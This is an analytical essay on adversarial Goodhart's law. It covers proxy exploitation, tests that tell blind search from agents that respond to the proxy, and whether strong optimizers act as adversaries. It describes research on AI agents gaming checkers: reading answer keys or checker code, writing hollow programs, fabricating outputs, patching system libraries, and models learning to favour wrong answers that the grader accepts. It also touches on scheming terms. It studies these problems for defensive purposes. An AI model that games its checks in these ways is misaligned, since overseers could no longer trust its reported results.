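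In *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim notes that accidental steering and coordination failure can affect even cooperating agents, whereas the other kinds need an adversary. In one of his models of accidental steering, each agent i controls a variable x_i, which is also its proxy. Every agent's goal is a + Σx_i while the sum is at most a threshold T, and a − Σx_i once it exceeds T. With T = 10 and eleven agents, if each sets its variable to 0.9, the sum is 9.9 and the goal is a + 9.9. If each raises its variable to 1, every proxy improves by 0.1, but the sum reaches 11 and the shared goal falls to a − 11, a result that no agent wanted or caused alone.

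Two automated sellers on Amazon once caused such a runaway. Each set its price with a simple linear rule, and together they raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

In one of Manheim's models of adversarial optimization, the victim wants a quantity x to be high and the opponent wants it to be low. The victim sees only a noisy reading of x, and another variable controls the amount of noise. The opponent steers the victim towards cases where x is low and the noise is large. For example, suppose a buyer can choose among ten honest offers and ten planted by an opponent. Each honest offer has a true value of 1, which she can judge with an error of standard deviation 1, while each planted offer has a true value of −1 and an error of standard deviation 4. The highest reading will average about 2.5 among the honest offers and about 5.2 among the planted ones,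 so if she takes the offer with the highest reading, it will usually be a planted one.

The proxy's errors are dangerous here because they are largest where the goal's value is low, as in the case El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed by hand. An opponent has a reason to make the errors depend on the goal in this way.

Manheim regarded the list as conceptually complete, although he limited it to failures of optimization and mostly to cases with two parties. The boundaries between the kinds are less settled. The draft classified the Campbell model as goal co-option, because the agent redirects the victim's optimization towards a new goal, but the published paper classified it as adversarial optimization.

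### Whether the category is too broad

Even before Manheim extended it, adversarial Goodhart covered a player lying, people breeding cobras for a bounty and an AI system biding its time, which have little in common except that someone other than the designer is involved. It is also defined by who acted and what they wanted, while regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart are defined by the statistical or causal relations between G, M and the designer's actions. This difference makes it hard to prove that the four categories do not overlap or that together they cover every case.

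The adversarial category overlaps with the others. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an agent can cause adversarial misalignment by creating extremal effects, worsening regressional ones or intervening causally. Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, therefore removes "adversarial" from the list of mechanisms and makes it one of two ways a mechanism can be triggered. In *naive* Goodhart, an honest attempt to optimize the proxy triggers the mechanism, while in *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately exploits the proxy for a goal that correlates negatively with the designer's.

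This definition is tidier, but it requires a negative correlation, which excludes the Campbell model, where the two goals are independent. Gao and colleagues use another definition, under which the system that the designer is optimizing must itself manipulate the proxy. That would exclude the basketball player, whom the scout only selects.

Another response is to keep the category and subdivide it with help from economics. A *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another whose interests differ. A commenter on *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* classed adversarial misalignment as a special case of this problem, and spoofing and goal co-option as special cases of adversarial misalignment. Rauba and Cepenas (2026) argue that researchers should treat multi-agent AI systems as principal-agent problems in general. They say that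 recent terms for AI scheming, such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", describe behaviour that the economic literature on mechanism design had already defined and offered ways to reduce. If so, economists have already drawn some of the distinctions that the taxonomy lacks. The principal-agent problem does not cover every case, though. The same commenter considered accidental steering new, and coordination failure a kind of large-scale prisoner's dilemma, which has no principal.

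Manheim conceded much of the objection in his reply. Commenting on *Robust Delegation* (2018), a post by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, he wrote that nothing special happens to metrics or models when there are several agents, and that the same three failures occur as with a single agent. But he thought problems of coordination, competition for resources and strategic behaviour can make those failures much worse in practice.

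This seems to be a correct account of how M diverges from G. Once the firm has screened its drafts strictly, the maintainer faces a proxy with larger errors and a correlation of 0.55 with the goal. A careless language model could have produced drafts with the same correlation, so the maintainer cannot tell from that number alone whether the firm or a careless model was responsible. Describing the divergence does not require a fourth kind of statistical failure.

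The cause still affects what the designer can expect next. Changing the test suite doesn't change a fixed model's drafts, but a new proxy with a new error X′ gives the firm a reason to screen by G_A · X′ instead. So a correlation the maintainer measured before the firm knew about the proxy is weak evidence of what the correlation will be afterwards.

Limiting optimization also helps less when an agent is exploiting the proxy. In the ball example, the goal kept rising until selection reached about one state in 10,000, so a designer who selected less strongly than that was safe. In the Campbell model with weak screening, a maintainer who accepts the whole top half already gives the firm half of the most it could get. Manheim accordingly thinks that methods that limit a system's own optimization can keep it from exploiting others or overoptimizing by accident, but do not stop other agents from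 exploiting it.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four effects tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with extremal Goodhart third and adversarial last. This is plausible for adversaries that a search must first find among its own candidates, but it does not hold for agents who are there from the beginning. A player can lie about his height to the first scout who asks, and the firm can profit from a maintainer who barely selects.

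Manheim's reduction faces a further problem when many agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* accepts that tests on a single AI agent might in theory reveal the same worrying behaviour, but argues that they cannot show how a larger swarm would develop or what it could do. So even if each failure in a group is of a familiar type, knowing the types does not let anyone predict the group's behaviour from its members.

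In adversarial Goodhart, the designer's choice of proxy changes which states are available, because some agent gains when high values of M coincide with its own goal. Responding to the proxy is not enough, since students who learn more because there is an exam raise both M and G. This category is narrower than Manheim's list. It excludes accidental steering and coordination failure, which don't require any agent to gain from the proxy's errors. It also excludes some forms of goal co-option, because an attacker who rewrites the grader replaces M and doesn't need to find its errors.

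## Tests that tell the two mechanisms apart

Both mechanisms can give a maintainer the same useless patch, but they lead to different predictions about other patches. The errors a blind search finds do not change, whereas an agent responds to what the proxy M rewards.

Four tests follow from this difference. *Goodhart Taxonomy* contains the basic ideas for three of them, although Garrabrant does not use them to separate the two effects. The fourth, the repair test, is an inference from the definitions alone.

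All four tests require a way to measure the goal G on individual outputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study reinforcement learning in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. They prove that the complete training record, including every answer, verdict and parameter, has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Training never uses the answers' actual correctness, so a monitor that reads only this record cannot detect failures or explain them. Detecting them requires checking accepted answers by other means.

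### Sampling without the optimizer

The *sampling test* compares optimized outputs with unoptimized ones that have the same score. The designer draws from the base distribution P, keeps the outputs with M = m, and counts how many lie in the failure set F. The designer then does the same with outputs from the optimized process. A process that selects only by score multiplies the probability of each state s by a weight w(M(s)). At a fixed score the weight is the same for every state, so it cancels:

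P_opt(F | M = m) = P(F | M = m).

Best-of-N with a fixed grader satisfies this equation if it breaks ties at random. So does the idealized form of reinforcement learning that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses as a stand-in for flexible optimization. In that case the weight is e^(λM), where λ sets the optimization pressure.

A higher failure rate after optimization therefore rules out selection by score alone, but it does not prove that there is an opponent. Causal Goodhart can also raise the rate. For example, a maintainer who deletes the failing tests would see more failures at a perfect score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes sampling as a check for causal Goodhart.

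Ordinary training can have the same effect. Let h be the share of failures among the accepted answers. Let v_F, v_C and v_R be the average directions in which a change to the model's parameters makes accepted failures, correct answers and rejected answers more probable. For training in infinitely small steps, Moya and colleagues show that h grows exactly when

(v_F − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + h·|v_F − v_C|² > 0.

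The product of the two differences is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours failures over correct answers. The squared term is never negative, and it grows with h because common failures contribute more to the training signal.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. The model first learned from demonstrations split equally between correct answers and wrong answers that the grader would accept. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Since this grader accepts every correct answer, about 98 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. The grader rewarded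 both kinds equally, so the model may have come to favor wrong answers because copying the hint was easier to learn than applying the rules.

An unchanged failure rate does not prove extremal Goodhart either. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, one proxy gives its highest score to a worthless output that makes up half of the base distribution. Selection makes the results worse from the start, yet the failure rate at that score never changes. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as a problem that typical outputs avoid, and this output is typical. So the designer must also check that the failing states are rare under P. Wahi's other proxy meets this condition, because its highest score goes to an output with a probability of 0.005 and a G of 0.1. As N grows, best-of-N first raises the average G from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.1.

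The base distribution must also be free of the agent's influence. If a firm screens its drafts before submitting them, the maintainer needs a sample of the unscreened drafts, because the submitted ones already contain the effect that the test is meant to find.

### Repairing the error

In the *repair test*, the designer fixes one known error in the grader and measures how often the other errors occur at the same score. Suppose 2 drafts in 100 are correct and pass every test, and 1 in 100 is wrong but passes. Of those wrong drafts, 60 percent pass because no test uses an empty list, and 40 percent because of another gap. Once the maintainer adds a test with an empty list, 2.4 drafts in 100 should pass, and the share of passing drafts that are wrong should fall from a third to a sixth. If it stays at a third, the writer has probably switched to exploiting the other gap.

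The maintainer has to count drafts here, not selected patches. With best-of-100, the share of requests that end in a patch exploiting the other gap rises from 12.7 to 15.2 percent after the repair. The model writes such patches no more often than before, but empty-list patches are no longer selected in their place.

Wahi distinguishes selection from a fixed generator, repeated adaptation to a fixed grader, and *co-adaptation*, in which people repair the grader and further optimization responds to the repair. The repair test detects co-adaptation. However, any model retrained on the repaired grader can co-adapt, whether or not it has an aim of its own, so failures that move after a repair show that the process responds to M but not why.

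Repair can still help when the process responds. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, note that additional human feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a learned grader. Gao and colleagues work out how much this might help if a designer retrains the grader at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. They assume that the constants a and b in their formula stay the same after each repair and that the distances d add up. With k rounds, the final gain in G is then

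d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Ten rounds add about 2.3·b·d to the gain from a single round. This assumes that b is constant, meaning each new grader is as hard to exploit as the last, which would be a strange assumption about an opponent who learns from every repair. Gains well below b·d·log k could be a sign that b is not constant, though one of the other assumptions could be wrong instead.

### Varying what the optimizer knows

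Garrabrant's suggestion to keep the proxy secret implies an *information test*. If secrecy prevents adversarial Goodhart, failures should become more common when the optimizer can learn how the grader works. The designer varies how much the optimizer can learn, keeps the task, the starting model and N the same, and compares failure rates at equal scores. Publishing the tests doesn't change the drafts of a language model that never sees those tests.

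*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has a design that would suit this test. It plants opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, in 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. Software then records whether the agent uses them. Researchers could run the same agent with and without a planted opportunity and compare the results. The software detects only the planted cheats, so it would miss an agent that cheated in another way.

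The useful comparison is between an optimizer that sees only the grader's scores and one that also sees the grader's code or its gradients, which show how the score changes with each small change to the input. Even the first optimizer learns something about the grader from each score, but without scores there would be no optimization to test.

### Adding a second grader

If a designer optimizes one proxy and has a second whose errors are independent of the first's, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using the second to estimate G accurately, as researchers do with held-out test data. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, describes a similar check that scores each run with both the training grader and a panel of graders that the robot's controller was never exposed to.

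Such a *second-grader test* is good at exposing failures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models to satisfy lists of criteria and compares a weak grader with a stronger reference panel. On medical questions, the weak grader's rate of wrongly giving credit started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, for models of three sizes. The loss also appeared on an external medical benchmark, where performance under the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while performance under a strong grader kept improving.

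*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) goes further by using an exact second grader, which is possible because the task's rules are executable code. Each training grader corrupts one stage of the reward calculation. Training on one of them produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every replication, and the difference was significant in most. This set-up would also suit the repair test, since researchers could restore the corrupted stage without changing anything else.

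None of these results identifies the mechanism, because both mechanisms open a gap between the graders. Selecting on both graders can also close that gap on average, even without an opponent. Let M₁ = G + X₁ and M₂ = G + X₂, where G and the two errors are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Among states with M₁ = 3, G and M₂ both average 1.5, so comparing the graders reveals that M₁ is too high. Now suppose the designer selects on the mean of M₁ and M₂ instead. Among states where that mean is 3, G averages 2, which is an improvement, but both graders overstate it by 1 on average, so comparing them no longer reveals the error.

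Errors that the graders share make the problem worse. Wahi warns that the graders on a panel may all prefer long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimization against the same panel can find such blind spots. He also distinguishes independent graders from independent inputs. New inputs can reveal that a system has memorized cases, but not that the judge is biased. In a production system he describes, a prompt change that adopted the judge's vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Giving the same judge more inputs would probably not have revealed this.

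The second-grader test is therefore a way to find failures, not to classify them. Classification has to rest on the other three.

### Hard cases

The definitions predict these results:

| Case | Failure rate at the same score, compared with the base | After a repair | With more knowledge of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| People seek out sugar | Same | Other foods stay as they were | No change |
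| A confectioner sells them candy | Same or higher | The confectioner changes the recipe | Rises |
| Best-of-N on a learned grader | Same | Drafts stay as they were | No change |
| Gradient ascent on a learned grader | Usually higher | Failures move | Rises |
| Evolution finds a simulator bug | Depends on the choice of base | Failures may move | No change if evolution sees only scores |
| A coding agent reads the expected outputs | Higher | Failures may move | Rises |

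The tests classify the processes that produce outputs rather than the outputs themselves. *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses the human taste for sugar as an example of extremal Goodhart. The taste evolved where sugar was scarce and went together with nutrition, and people who later sought out sugar ate far too much of it. If a confectioner makes candy to profit from this taste, a piece may be exactly as sweet and as poor in nutrients as one that people would have made for themselves. The sampling test then finds no difference. A difference appears when tastes change, because the confectioner has a reason to change the recipe in response, while sugar beets don't respond to people's tastes.

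Best-of-N is the clearest case of selection. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's controller proposes N actions and an imperfect grader picks one. In one example, as N increased from 5 to 50, the grader's score for the chosen action kept rising, while an accurate simulator's score for that action fell. Raising N added candidates but didn't steer any of them towards the grader's errors.

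Gradient ascent does steer, because it repeatedly changes an output in whatever direction raises M fastest. It can therefore reach a high score in ways that ordinary outputs hardly ever would. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used a related method to attack their own detector of cheating by coding agents. They used gradients to propose replacements for single tokens (words or parts of words) and kept the ones that worked. One replacement raised the detector's estimated probability of cheating from 0.3 to 87.7 percent.

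All three tests that bear on the mechanism classify gradient ascent as adversarial, even though it is only a procedure for increasing M. The tests measure whether failures respond to the proxy, but adversarial Goodhart also requires an agent that gains from those failures. Because the tests do not measure intention, they do not settle a question Fronsdal leaves open, which is whether anyone can clearly distinguish honest optimization of a flawed proxy from deliberate exploitation.

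Reinforcement learning on a learned grader lies between these cases. Gao and colleagues compared it with best-of-N at equal proxy scores and found that reinforcement learning had a lower G at first but later reached a higher peak. If it had searched for the grader's errors, its G would probably have remained lower. The comparison uses average scores instead of matching individual outputs, so it is only a rough version of the sampling test.

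The tests give the most conflicting results for evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' anecdotes about computer programs they bred, some of which thwarted them by exploiting a bug in the code. Each generation descends from the winners of the previous one, so the base distribution is unclear. If it is the random variants in the current generation, the winners fail as often as other variants with the same score. If it is the first random generation, there may be no failure rate to compare, because no program in it came close to that score. If the researcher fixes the bug and runs evolution again, the new programs may exploit another one, which looks adversarial.

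Extremal seems the better label, because the mutations are random and do not depend on where the bugs are. The label also fits a case from Krakovna and colleagues, in which a simulated robot meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem was the designer's incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, rather than the bug itself. Such assumptions can hold for ordinary walking and fail for movements that nobody had tried.

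For the coding agent that reads the expected outputs, the tests largely agree on the mechanism. A program written without access to the answers will rarely print them all unless it computes them, so perfect scores from programs that don't compute the answers should be much more common among agents with access. If the maintainer hides the file, this failure disappears, but an agent seeking the answers will look for them elsewhere.

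### Hollow implementations and extracted answers

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published 3,632 runs in which AI agents passed the automated checks of command-line tasks without solving them as intended. They sorted the runs into eleven overlapping categories. Belenky and colleagues write that these categories map onto the four Goodhart effects, and assign an effect to four of them:

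| Category | Runs | What the agent does | Assigned effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with a program that has no real logic | Extremal |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Fabricates the expected outputs without computing them | Extremal |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Satisfies the letter of the task but violates its intent | Causal |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the checker's code or the answer keys | Adversarial |

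The tests support the adversarial label for structural extraction, which by definition depends on information about the checker. The extremal label for hollow implementations is much harder to defend. Belenky and colleagues define the extremal effect as occurring when, past some threshold, further optimization of the proxy makes outcomes worse with respect to the goal. They argue that a hollow implementation satisfies the checker "to the point of pathology". But these checkers either reward a run or don't, so a hollow program gets the same score as a legitimate one. That score is not extreme, since agents in the same dataset also earned it in 2,352 runs by solving the task legitimately.

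Hollow programs could still be extremal if they are a rare type of state that only a strong search finds. The sampling test could check this by counting how often agents write hollow programs without being told to cheat. The dataset cannot provide that count because all of its runs without an instruction to cheat are legitimate solutions.

The way Bercovich and colleagues collected the runs also counts against the extremal label. They instructed the agent in each task to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. Belenky and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal, so all these runs are adversarial by that definition.

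Their analysis suggests that knowledge of the checker matters outside the extraction category too. They measured how much each action contributed to their detector's verdict, and about 54 percent of the total in cheating runs came from the first fifth of the run. In a recurring pattern, the agent first inspected the checker and then exploited it. This result covers cheating runs in general, so it does not show that hollow implementations depend on such an inspection. An information test with the checker's code hidden would show whether they do.

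Comparing the categories at all is also a problem, because "hollow implementation" describes a finished program and "structural extraction" describes how an agent obtained its answers. An agent that reads the expected outputs and writes a program to print them fits both. Bercovich and colleagues assigned 6,447 labels to the 3,632 runs, or almost 1.8 per run, so such overlaps must be common. Under the proposed mapping, a run can be both extremal and adversarial merely because it has two labels.

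The causal label for constraint loopholes is also doubtful, because causal Goodhart should disappear under sampling, but a program that exploits a loophole is just as bad if somebody finds it by sampling. The causal label fits other categories better, such as the 428 runs in which the agent replaced or patched system programs and libraries, and the 322 in which it altered shared data through side channels. Fronsdal calls this kind of mechanism *tampering* and notes that it does not require an extreme value of M.

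Belenky and colleagues suggest labelling each run with its Goodhart effect and the defect in the checker that allowed it. This would be more informative than labelling whole categories, if the labels also record what the agent knew about the checker. For example, a program that passes the tests without solving the problem could well be extremal if it was found by sampling thousands of drafts from a model that never saw the tests, but not if it came from an agent that had read them.

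### One failure with both mechanisms

Some failures need both labels for a better reason. Garrabrant points out that an adversary can use extremal states because they are few. A designer who searches for the highest M selects only the state that scores highest, so an agent who controls a few of the top-scoring states can decide the outcome.

In the ball example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5, the agent needs to replace very few states. Suppose it replaces one state in 100,000 with a planted state just inside the boundary, at M = 4.8 and G = −1.4. The overall correlation changes by less than 0.0002, and an audit of 10,000 random states would miss the planted ones nine times out of ten. A designer who picks the state with the highest M out of 100 draws a planted one only once in 1,000 attempts. A designer who picks from 100,000 draws at least one in 63 percent of attempts and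 then almost always selects it, so the average G of the selected state falls from 2.6 to about 0.1.

The sampling test can show how much of the shortfall in G comes from the boundary and how much from the agent. If the relation seen in ordinary states continued, states with M = 4.8 would have an average G of 3.8. Natural states with that score average only about 1.3, because the boundary excludes anything better, and the planted state has a G of −1.4. The boundary therefore accounts for about half of the shortfall and the agent for the other half. In practice the designer would have to estimate the average for natural states, since those with M = 4.8 almost never occur.

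If the agent could no longer learn what M rewards, it could not place its states at the top, and its half of the shortfall would disappear. A search strong enough to reach M = 4.8 would still find states with an average G of 1.3 instead of 3.8.

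## Whether an optimizer without malice counts as an adversary

Gradient ascent on a learned grader looks adversarial under the tests of the previous section, although it is only a procedure for raising a number. Some people who work on AI safety treat every strong optimizer of a proxy this way. Their argument has four steps:

1. A search ranks candidates by the grader's output, M.
2. The grader overrates some candidates.
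3. A strong search favours the candidates that the grader overrates.
4. The search therefore puts the same pressure on the grader as an opponent would, even though nothing in it wants harm.

DragonGod, a contributor to the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, questioned this conclusion. DragonGod accepted that a public chatbot has to withstand attack, because some of its users try to break it. But DragonGod argued that a system trying to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so its designer must have made a serious mistake somewhere else. DragonGod also understood how several competing AI systems could put hostile pressure on one another, but could not see where such pressure would come from if there were only one system.

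One reply in the discussion places the source in the agent's own planning module. Such an agent might have three learned parts: a world model that predicts what actions lead to, an action network that suggests promising actions, and a value network that estimates how good the resulting state would be. The agent searches many possible futures and takes the action with the highest estimated value. The value network is the grader, and its estimates are M. If it gives a few bad futures enormous values, the search will tend to return one of them. The reply concludes that designers must treat such planning modules as adversaries.

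A limited version of step 3 follows from arithmetic. Let X(s) = M(s) − G(s) be the grader's error on a plan s. Among the plans that the agent considers, let ŝ be the one with the highest M and s* the one with the highest G. Since M(ŝ) ≥ M(s*),

G(s*) − G(ŝ) ≤ X(ŝ) − X(s*).

If the chosen plan yields 5 fewer units of G than the best plan, the grader's error must favour the chosen plan by at least 5 units. So a pure maximizer of M does damage only through the grader's errors. But those errors need not cause damage. If the grader overrates every plan by the same amount, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and the search finds the best plan.

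### Indifference and sabotage

Several contributors to DragonGod's discussion defend step 4 with examples of people who exploit a measure without hostility. Soviet companies gamed their production targets because that was the easiest way to meet them, not because they hated the government. In another example, players of a tabletop game discover that its home-made rules let them turn bread, garlic and a healing potion into an enormous explosion. This ruins the battles the game master had planned, but the players have nothing against him and only want to win.

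These examples establish that indifference can do harm, but not that it does as much harm as hostility. Suppose a learned grader awards points to patches. Each hour of real repair raises G by 1, while each hour spent on impressing the grader, for example with reassuring comments in the code, raises only M. Compare an agent that wants the highest possible M with a saboteur who wants the lowest possible G and needs 10 points to get a patch accepted:

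| Hours available | Points per hour of repair | Points per hour of impressing | G from the maximizer | G from the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in total | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 in total | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 for each activity | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The saboteur does no repair work in any of the three cases. The maximizer does as much damage as the saboteur only when repair and impressing the grader compete for the same hours and impressing the grader earns more points. In the other two cases, the maximizer does all the repair work it can, because repair also earns points.

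This comparison relies on one contributor's distinction between two properties of a proxy. The stronger property, which the term "adversarial robustness" suggests, is that the proxy can withstand somebody who tries to minimize G while maximizing M. Often a designer needs only the weaker property, which is that strong selection on M still produces comparably strong selection on G. The graders in the last two rows have only the weaker property. The contributor adds that the weaker property may essentially require the stronger one if M and G both depend on a limited resource. The second row suggests that a shared resource is not enough, and that exploiting the proxy's errors must also raise M more than honest work does.

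The same condition applies to an argument that another contributor credits to the AI researcher Stuart Russell. If a designer leaves out some of the variables that people care about, an optimizer is likely to set those variables to extreme values. But it has a reason to change them only if doing so frees up something the proxy rewards, as when an agent saves time by neglecting whatever the tests do not cover. A critic in the discussion objects that the parameters of deep learning systems mostly do not grow to extreme values, but concedes that the example is mostly irrelevant. The objection misses the main point because Russell is concerned with what the system does to the world, not with its internal parameters.

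### Maxwell's objection

In *The Goodhart Game*, John Maxwell (2019) denies that Goodhart's law involves an opponent and disputes the analogy with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that somebody designs to make a learned model fail. He argues that in Goodhart's law, the AI system selects an input to maximize something and may or may not handle that input badly, whereas an opponent selects an input because the system handles it badly. He thinks the two problems have little in common except that models make errors, although he concedes that both opponents and optimization may push a model away from the inputs on which it performs well.

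Maxwell shows that an opponent with a slightly more accurate classifier can find another classifier's mistakes without knowing any correct answers. Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, one with 99 percent accuracy and the other with 99.9 percent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the better one is right about 10 times out of 11, so its owner can find the weaker one's mistakes by looking for disagreements. Maxwell infers that a full defence against adversarial examples would require perfect accuracy on every problem, which he considers an unreasonable demand.

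A commenter, Gurkenglas, replied that this argument proves too much. If a detector mistakes a close-up of the sun for a cat, it has made an error, but the picture is not an adversarial example because it is far from any image an attacker would be likely to start from. Maxwell answered that he counts as adversarial any input that someone can use to deliberately cause a mistake. This broader definition suits planning better, since an agent that invents plans need not stay close to a given starting point.

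Maxwell proposes a contest that measures Goodhart's law directly, instead of using adversarial examples. Each program receives some values of an unknown function and guesses where the function is highest within a permitted region. Its penalty is the true maximum minus the value at its guess, which is the left-hand side of the inequality above. Most values are negative, as most actions open to a powerful system would be harmful. An uncertain program may abstain and score zero. The permitted region may contain few or none of the known values, so programs must also handle unfamiliar inputs.

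If the region contains only two points, and somebody has chosen them by studying the program's errors, the contest becomes the usual adversarial setting. Maxwell calls this an unusual special case because real choices rarely involve exactly two options, one of them designed to deceive. He suspects that having more options makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, since a program can choose the input with the best recorded result.

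Maxwell is right that an adversary usually doesn't choose the options an optimizer faces. But a search that generates its own options and keeps the one with the highest estimate can go wrong without one. A large set of options helps a program that prefers recorded results but harms one that trusts its estimates equally everywhere. Maxwell also concedes that the best recorded action may be useless to a real agent, because it was best only in particular circumstances.

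### Whether the search reaches the errors

Even if exploiting the grader's errors scores higher than honest work, a search can exploit only the errors it finds. In DragonGod's discussion, a critic of the planning-module reply argues that the module is a tool that the rest of the system uses, not an independent agent. The critic adds that people mostly plan by building on methods that have worked before, rather than by scoring every possible plan and taking the highest result. An agent could aim its search at the grader's errors or at ordinary ways of doing its task, and the existence of errors does not determine which it will do.

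How easily a search reaches an error depends on how it generates candidates. Suppose a language model produces a certain kind of deceptive patch once in a billion drafts, and the grader scores that patch 5 points above all others. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 will draw such a patch in about one request in 100,000, so the maintainer will almost never see it, however badly the grader overrates it.

Now replace best-of-N with the idealized optimizer that multiplies the probability of each patch by e^(λM). The odds of getting the deceptive patch become

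10⁻⁹ · e^(5λ).

The chance is still only about 2 in 100,000 at λ = 2, but it is almost 99 percent at λ = 5. This optimizer favours an error in proportion to its score even if no earlier search found it, so as λ grows it exploits any error that has a positive probability and a score above all others. Step 3 holds without qualification for this optimizer.

Real reinforcement learning rewards only the outputs that the model produces. A training run with ten million drafts has about a 1 percent chance of containing the deceptive patch, if training does not make the patch more likely. A patch that never appears cannot earn a reward, so training may not teach the model to write it.

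Training might still make an extremely rare patch fairly common in stages. Suppose it rewards patches that handle one test as a special case, so the model writes them more often. The model may then become more likely to treat other tests the same way. Whether this happens depends on how the model generalizes, which the grader's error rate on the original drafts does not measure.

How designers correct errors also affects whether the agent learns to look for exploits. Suppose an agent finds a new error in its value network about every 100 training steps, and human feedback removes the error 50 steps later. During those 50 steps, training rewards whatever led the agent to try the exploit. If the feedback changes only the value network, the agent stops using that exploit, but nothing penalizes its habit of looking for exploits. Ordinary competent work earns rewards during all 100 steps, though,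 and could displace the habit. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much more reward the exploits earn. Designers could also penalize the part of the agent that proposes actions, but this might discourage it from trying anything unusual, including good ideas.

The planning-module reply exempted the language models of its time because they had no such module, and argued that OpenAI needed adversarial robustness only to deal with hostile users. Another contributor to the discussion made a similar point about ChatGPT, which had many known weaknesses but did not steer itself towards them, so users who did not try to break it were mostly unaffected. This is less reassuring for coding agents trained with reinforcement learning to pass a checker, because their training rewards them when the checker wrongly passes their work.

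### Agents that value outcomes

A more basic objection to step 4 concerns what the agent wants. Suppose two coding agents have the same internal grader. One plan in 100,000 is worthless but gets the grader's highest rating, and the grader judges all other plans correctly. The *grader-maximizing* agent wants a plan with the highest possible rating, while the *outcome-valuing* agent wants working software and treats ratings as evidence of what will work.

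If either agent generates a million plans and takes the one with the highest rating, it will almost certainly choose a worthless plan. The grader-maximizing agent gets exactly what it wanted, but the outcome-valuing agent fails by its own standard. If the outcome-valuing agent knows how its grader goes wrong, it therefore has a reason to search less widely or to check the winner in some other way. If it considers only three plans, the chance that any of them is worthless is 3 in 100,000.

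The distinction depends on what an agent wants after training, not on whether it tampers with the grader. An agent trained with a grader may end up wanting a good score, a good outcome or something else. A grader-maximizing agent might never touch the program that scores its plans and still look for plans that the program would overrate.

A contributor to DragonGod's discussion cites people as proof that a mind can manage with imperfect values. People's goals do not withstand every possible input, but people get by because they do not look for the inputs that would mislead them most. The contributor asks readers to imagine a 30,000-word book that a genie wrote to convince them as strongly as possible that it contains the solution to AI alignment. Someone who knows how the genie wrote the book has good reason to distrust it, however convincing it is.

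The human example is only moderately reassuring. People fall for scams and adopt destructive ideologies, even though each person considers far fewer ideas than a powerful AI system could. Some of these errors come from deliberate deception by others, which supports the view that dangerous inputs usually arise only when an opponent creates them. But other errors come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that explored as many ideas as a whole society might make such mistakes often without looking for them.

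To be cautious about its own judgement, an agent also needs a way to recognize mistakes. It can compare its forecast of how good a patch will be with its later assessment of the patch. If users report that a highly rated patch fails on empty lists, the agent can learn to distrust similar ratings. But if its later assessment only reruns the same tests, it will never discover the problem. An outcome-valuing agent can therefore guard against errors that it would recognize afterwards, but not against errors in the standard it uses to judge the result.

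Instilling the right values is difficult. In the running example, one passing patch in three is wrong, so a maintainer who rewards an agent for passing patches gives a third of the rewards to wrong ones. The agent might learn to value working software, or it might learn to value programs that look finished. In the second case, it would pursue that aim with all its planning ability and have no reason to doubt itself. The maintainer would still face a strong optimizer of the wrong measure, but that measure would now be one of the agent's own values.

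Valuing outcomes therefore does not remove the gap between what the designer wants and what the agent pursues, though it may make the gap smaller or less dangerous. Someone who values candy does not stop valuing it because one minor habit connected with it disappears, and small differences between two people's values usually do little harm. A maximizer that scores every possible plan is more vulnerable to errors, since it may choose a plan because that plan is badly overrated. But some errors in an agent's values are serious. An agent that has learned to value pictures of diamonds as much as diamonds may produce only pictures, because they are easier to make. How much safer an outcome-valuing agent is depends on which errors remain after training, and nobody can determine that just from knowing that it values outcomes.

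In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different aim gains when the proxy M is high for the wrong reason. A grader-maximizing agent fits this description even if it has no ill will, because its own goal, G_A, is M itself. A search procedure that ranks finished candidates does not fit because it has no aim, though an agent may use it as a tool. An outcome-valuing agent that chooses a bad plan by mistake does not fit either, because it loses by its own standard.

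### Training on the grader's signal

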